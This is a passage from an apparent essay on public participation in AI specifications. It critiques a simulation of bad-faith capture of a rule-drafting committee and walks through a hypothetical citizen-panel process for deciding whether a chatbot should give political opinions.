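The figure of three quarters follows from how the committee is made up. By assumption, all 25 developers are honest, as are about half of the 25 citizens. If a share b of the committee acts in bad faith, the expected share of votes for a harmful provision is

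0.15 × (1 − b) + 0.95 × b = 0.15 + 0.8b

When a quarter of citizens act in bad faith, a harmful provision gets about 35 per cent of the votes and normally fails. When half do, it gets 55 per cent and normally passes, so without the seats reserved for honest developers, they would be enough to take over the text. When Beltoft and colleagues gave developers a quarter of the seats or fewer and had at least three quarters of citizens act in bad faith, nearly every provision in a typical text was harmful.

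If all the developers acted in bad faith and every citizen was honest, the formula would again put b at a half, and harmful provisions would usually pass. Beltoft and colleagues say they assume honest developers for simplicity, but that assumption leaves out the danger that the GM cases give most reason to fear, a sponsor with an interest in the result.

Other assumptions make the task easier than it would be in practice. One is that the bad actors do not coordinate, though an organised campaign would. Another is that a provision is either harmful or harmless, though people disagree about what counts as harm when the provision is a default on political opinions.

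The measure of stability also does not account for what is missing from the text. The committee could handle 20 items a round, but each round citizens sent it about 20 new proposals plus claims of disagreement. Even when everyone was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and 23 per cent of the harmless proposals were not in the text. Proposals written by AI could make the queue much longer. The simulation is more useful as a warning about the committee's workload and the division of seats than as evidence that a real process would resist capture.

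### An example: should a chatbot give political opinions?

Suppose a company must decide what its chatbot does when a user asks whom to vote for, or what it thinks about abortion. The chatbot currently describes the main positions and gives no opinion. The company publishes that default and says it will reconsider it. It names the head of the team that writes the specification as the person who will reply to the public's proposals within eight weeks of receiving them. The evaluators sign their contract and publish their criteria on the same day.

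The question "Should a chatbot share political opinions?" is too vague, because one person will imagine a question about tax rates and another will imagine a speech for a dictator. The organisers therefore prepare 12 sample conversations. Before choosing them, they hold a few open discussions in which a facilitator asks people only what they think about chatbots and politics. They also meet party workers, campaigners, journalists and election officials, who can suggest conversations and witnesses but will not sit on the panels.

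The company can't afford panels everywhere, so it picks three countries with different political systems. In each, a survey firm questions a random sample of 1,000 people, including some who never use chatbots, and checks for machine-written answers. Half read about a chatbot that gives "its opinion" and half about one that gives "its honest view", so the organisers can measure how much the wording affects the answers.

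In each country, the organisers then recruit two panels of 30 people in the same way and keep them apart. If one person in ten holds a view, a random panel of this size has a 96 per cent chance of including someone who holds it. The members try different versions of the chatbot, question witnesses and may change the question they were given. Suppose that four of the six panels worry less about the chatbot's own opinions than about a political party running a chatbot on the company's model, and ask whether users would have to be told that the party runs it. If both panels in a country raise this separately, it is less likely to be due to who happened to be selected.

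The panels draft rules. Staff may point out that a rule is unworkable, but any new wording goes back to the panels. New samples of the public then vote on the final text, and the company replies:

| Proposed rule | Countries with a majority in favour | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the main positions fairly and do not volunteer an opinion | 3 | Adopted as settled |
| Give an opinion if the user asks for one | 1 | Contested. The chatbot will decline by default, but users can read the minority version and switch it on |
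| Tell users when a party or campaign has written the chatbot's instructions | 3 | Accepted. This needs a change to the product, which the company will make by a stated date |
| Refuse all help with political persuasion | 2 | Refused, because a citizen could no longer get help with a letter to her representative. The company will limit bulk messages instead |
| Obey restrictions on campaigning just before an election | 3 | Underdetermined, because the laws differ and a user may be abroad |

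People who wanted a ban on political persuasion would not get one, but they could dispute the company's reason for refusing. They might argue that a campaign could get around a limit on bulk messages by opening thousands of accounts. The company would have to answer that argument at the next review.

A year later, the evaluators rerun the 12 conversations to see whether the chatbot follows the new rules. They also check that the rules are still in the specification and that the company has met its deadline for telling users about party chatbots.

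The work up to the company's reply might take nine months, but OpenAI usually writes its specification for no more than about three months ahead. If an election fell during those nine months, the company would need an interim rule and should label it as interim so that nobody mistakes it for the public's answer.
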